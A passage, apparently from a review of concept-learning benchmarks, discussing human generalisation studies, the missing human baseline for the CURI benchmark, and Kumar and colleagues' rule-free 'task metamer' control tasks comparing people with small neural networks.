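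People generalised in sensible ways, and a Bayesian model that searches for drawing programs predicted their choices well. According to the fitted model, people strongly assumed that rotating a figure or attaching its parts at different places does not change its category.

In a second task, people made new examples, and the model did not fully capture what they made. If the examples they were given nearly completed a pattern, such as a set of orientations with one missing, people overwhelmingly chose the missing one. Zhou and colleagues needed a second model, with neural networks inside its programs, to capture such preferences. A yes-or-no test of whether a figure belongs would miss them, because it doesn't measure which figure a person would think of first.

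### CURI has no human baseline

Vedantam and colleagues compare their networks with two ideal learners but not with people, so we don't know whether 87% balanced accuracy on new random concepts is below, near or above what most people would score. A person might understand the task and still fall well short of the strong oracle, which is a demanding standard.

A human study couldn't use mAP directly, because 44,787 scenes are too many for a person to rank. People could classify the query scenes or rank a few dozen, and the networks would have to be scored on the same smaller task. Some episodes would also need a fairer presentation, such as a grid drawn over the scene, because it is hard to tell from a picture whether an object is at position 6 or 7 of 8.

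People's assumptions could also lower their scores. If people tend to ignore position, as Zhou and colleagues' participants ignored rotation, they would do badly on rules about position, which are among the most frequent in CURI. Their low scores would then reflect a mismatch between their prior and the benchmark's, and would be weak evidence about whether they can compose concepts.

A human baseline also wouldn't test systematicity the way the splits do, because people already know every word that a split holds out. Its most useful result would be accuracy for each concept. If people found the 750 test concepts on colour and position easier than others, composition would explain less of the networks' high scores on those concepts.

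### Control tasks with no rule

Human and machine scores are easier to interpret alongside a second task that looks the same but has no rule to find. In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) built such pairs and called the controls "task metamers", after colours that look identical but are made of different light.

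Their game uses a grid of 7 × 7 covered tiles. A player uncovers tiles one at a time and tries to find all the red ones while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. In the rule-based version, the red tiles form a pattern such as a symmetrical figure, a rectangle, a pyramid or a shape and its copy. There are eight such patterns. The researchers made the controls for each one as follows:

1. They trained a small network to predict a hidden tile from the other 48, using boards that follow the rule.
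2. They started with a random board, hid one tile, and recoloured it at random with the probabilities that the network gave.
3. They repeated this for every tile on the board, 20 times over.

The resulting boards have about the same number of red tiles as the originals, and neighbouring tiles match about as often, but no rule generated them. Kumar and colleagues compared the two kinds of board on the number of red tiles, matches between neighbours and matches among groups of three, and found significant differences only for the pyramid and symmetry boards.

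They tested 800 people, 50 on each of the 16 kinds of board, and trained a recurrent network separately on each kind. On average, people did better on the rule-based boards than on the controls, which had no rule, while the network did better on the controls. Three other architectures, including a transformer, showed the same pattern as the network. The network also did worse than people on seven of the eight rule-based tasks. On one partly uncovered symmetrical board, it tended to pick a tile that had to be blue by symmetry, while most people picked one that had to be red.

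There were exceptions for both people and the recurrent network. People did no better with symmetry than with its control, and the recurrent network did better on real rectangles and crosses than on their controls. The networks were small and learned from scratch, while people already knew what a pyramid looks like before playing the game. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what this kind of training produces but weak evidence about large pretrained models.

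A concept benchmark could use the same idea. For CURI's concept "exactly two objects are blue", the control could use positive scenes of four objects, each blue with probability one half. These scenes would contain two blue objects on average, but exactly two only 37.5% of the time. A network that relies on the share of blue objects would do about equally well on the real concept and the control, once its scores are adjusted for how well an ideal learner could do on each. A network that had learned to count would do much better on the real concept. Unlike the current test, this comparison would separate the two explanations for a good counting score.

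The builders would have to choose carefully which statistics to match. If they also matched how often two objects are blue together, every control scene would have to contain exactly two blue objects, which is the rule itself. For "all objects are blue", matching the share of blue objects already reproduces the rule, so no control of this kind is possible. Kumar and colleagues avoided the problem because a rule like symmetry connects many tiles at once, and matching tiles in groups of up to three doesn't recreate it. Many of CURI's most frequent concepts are very short, so the method would suit its longer concepts better.
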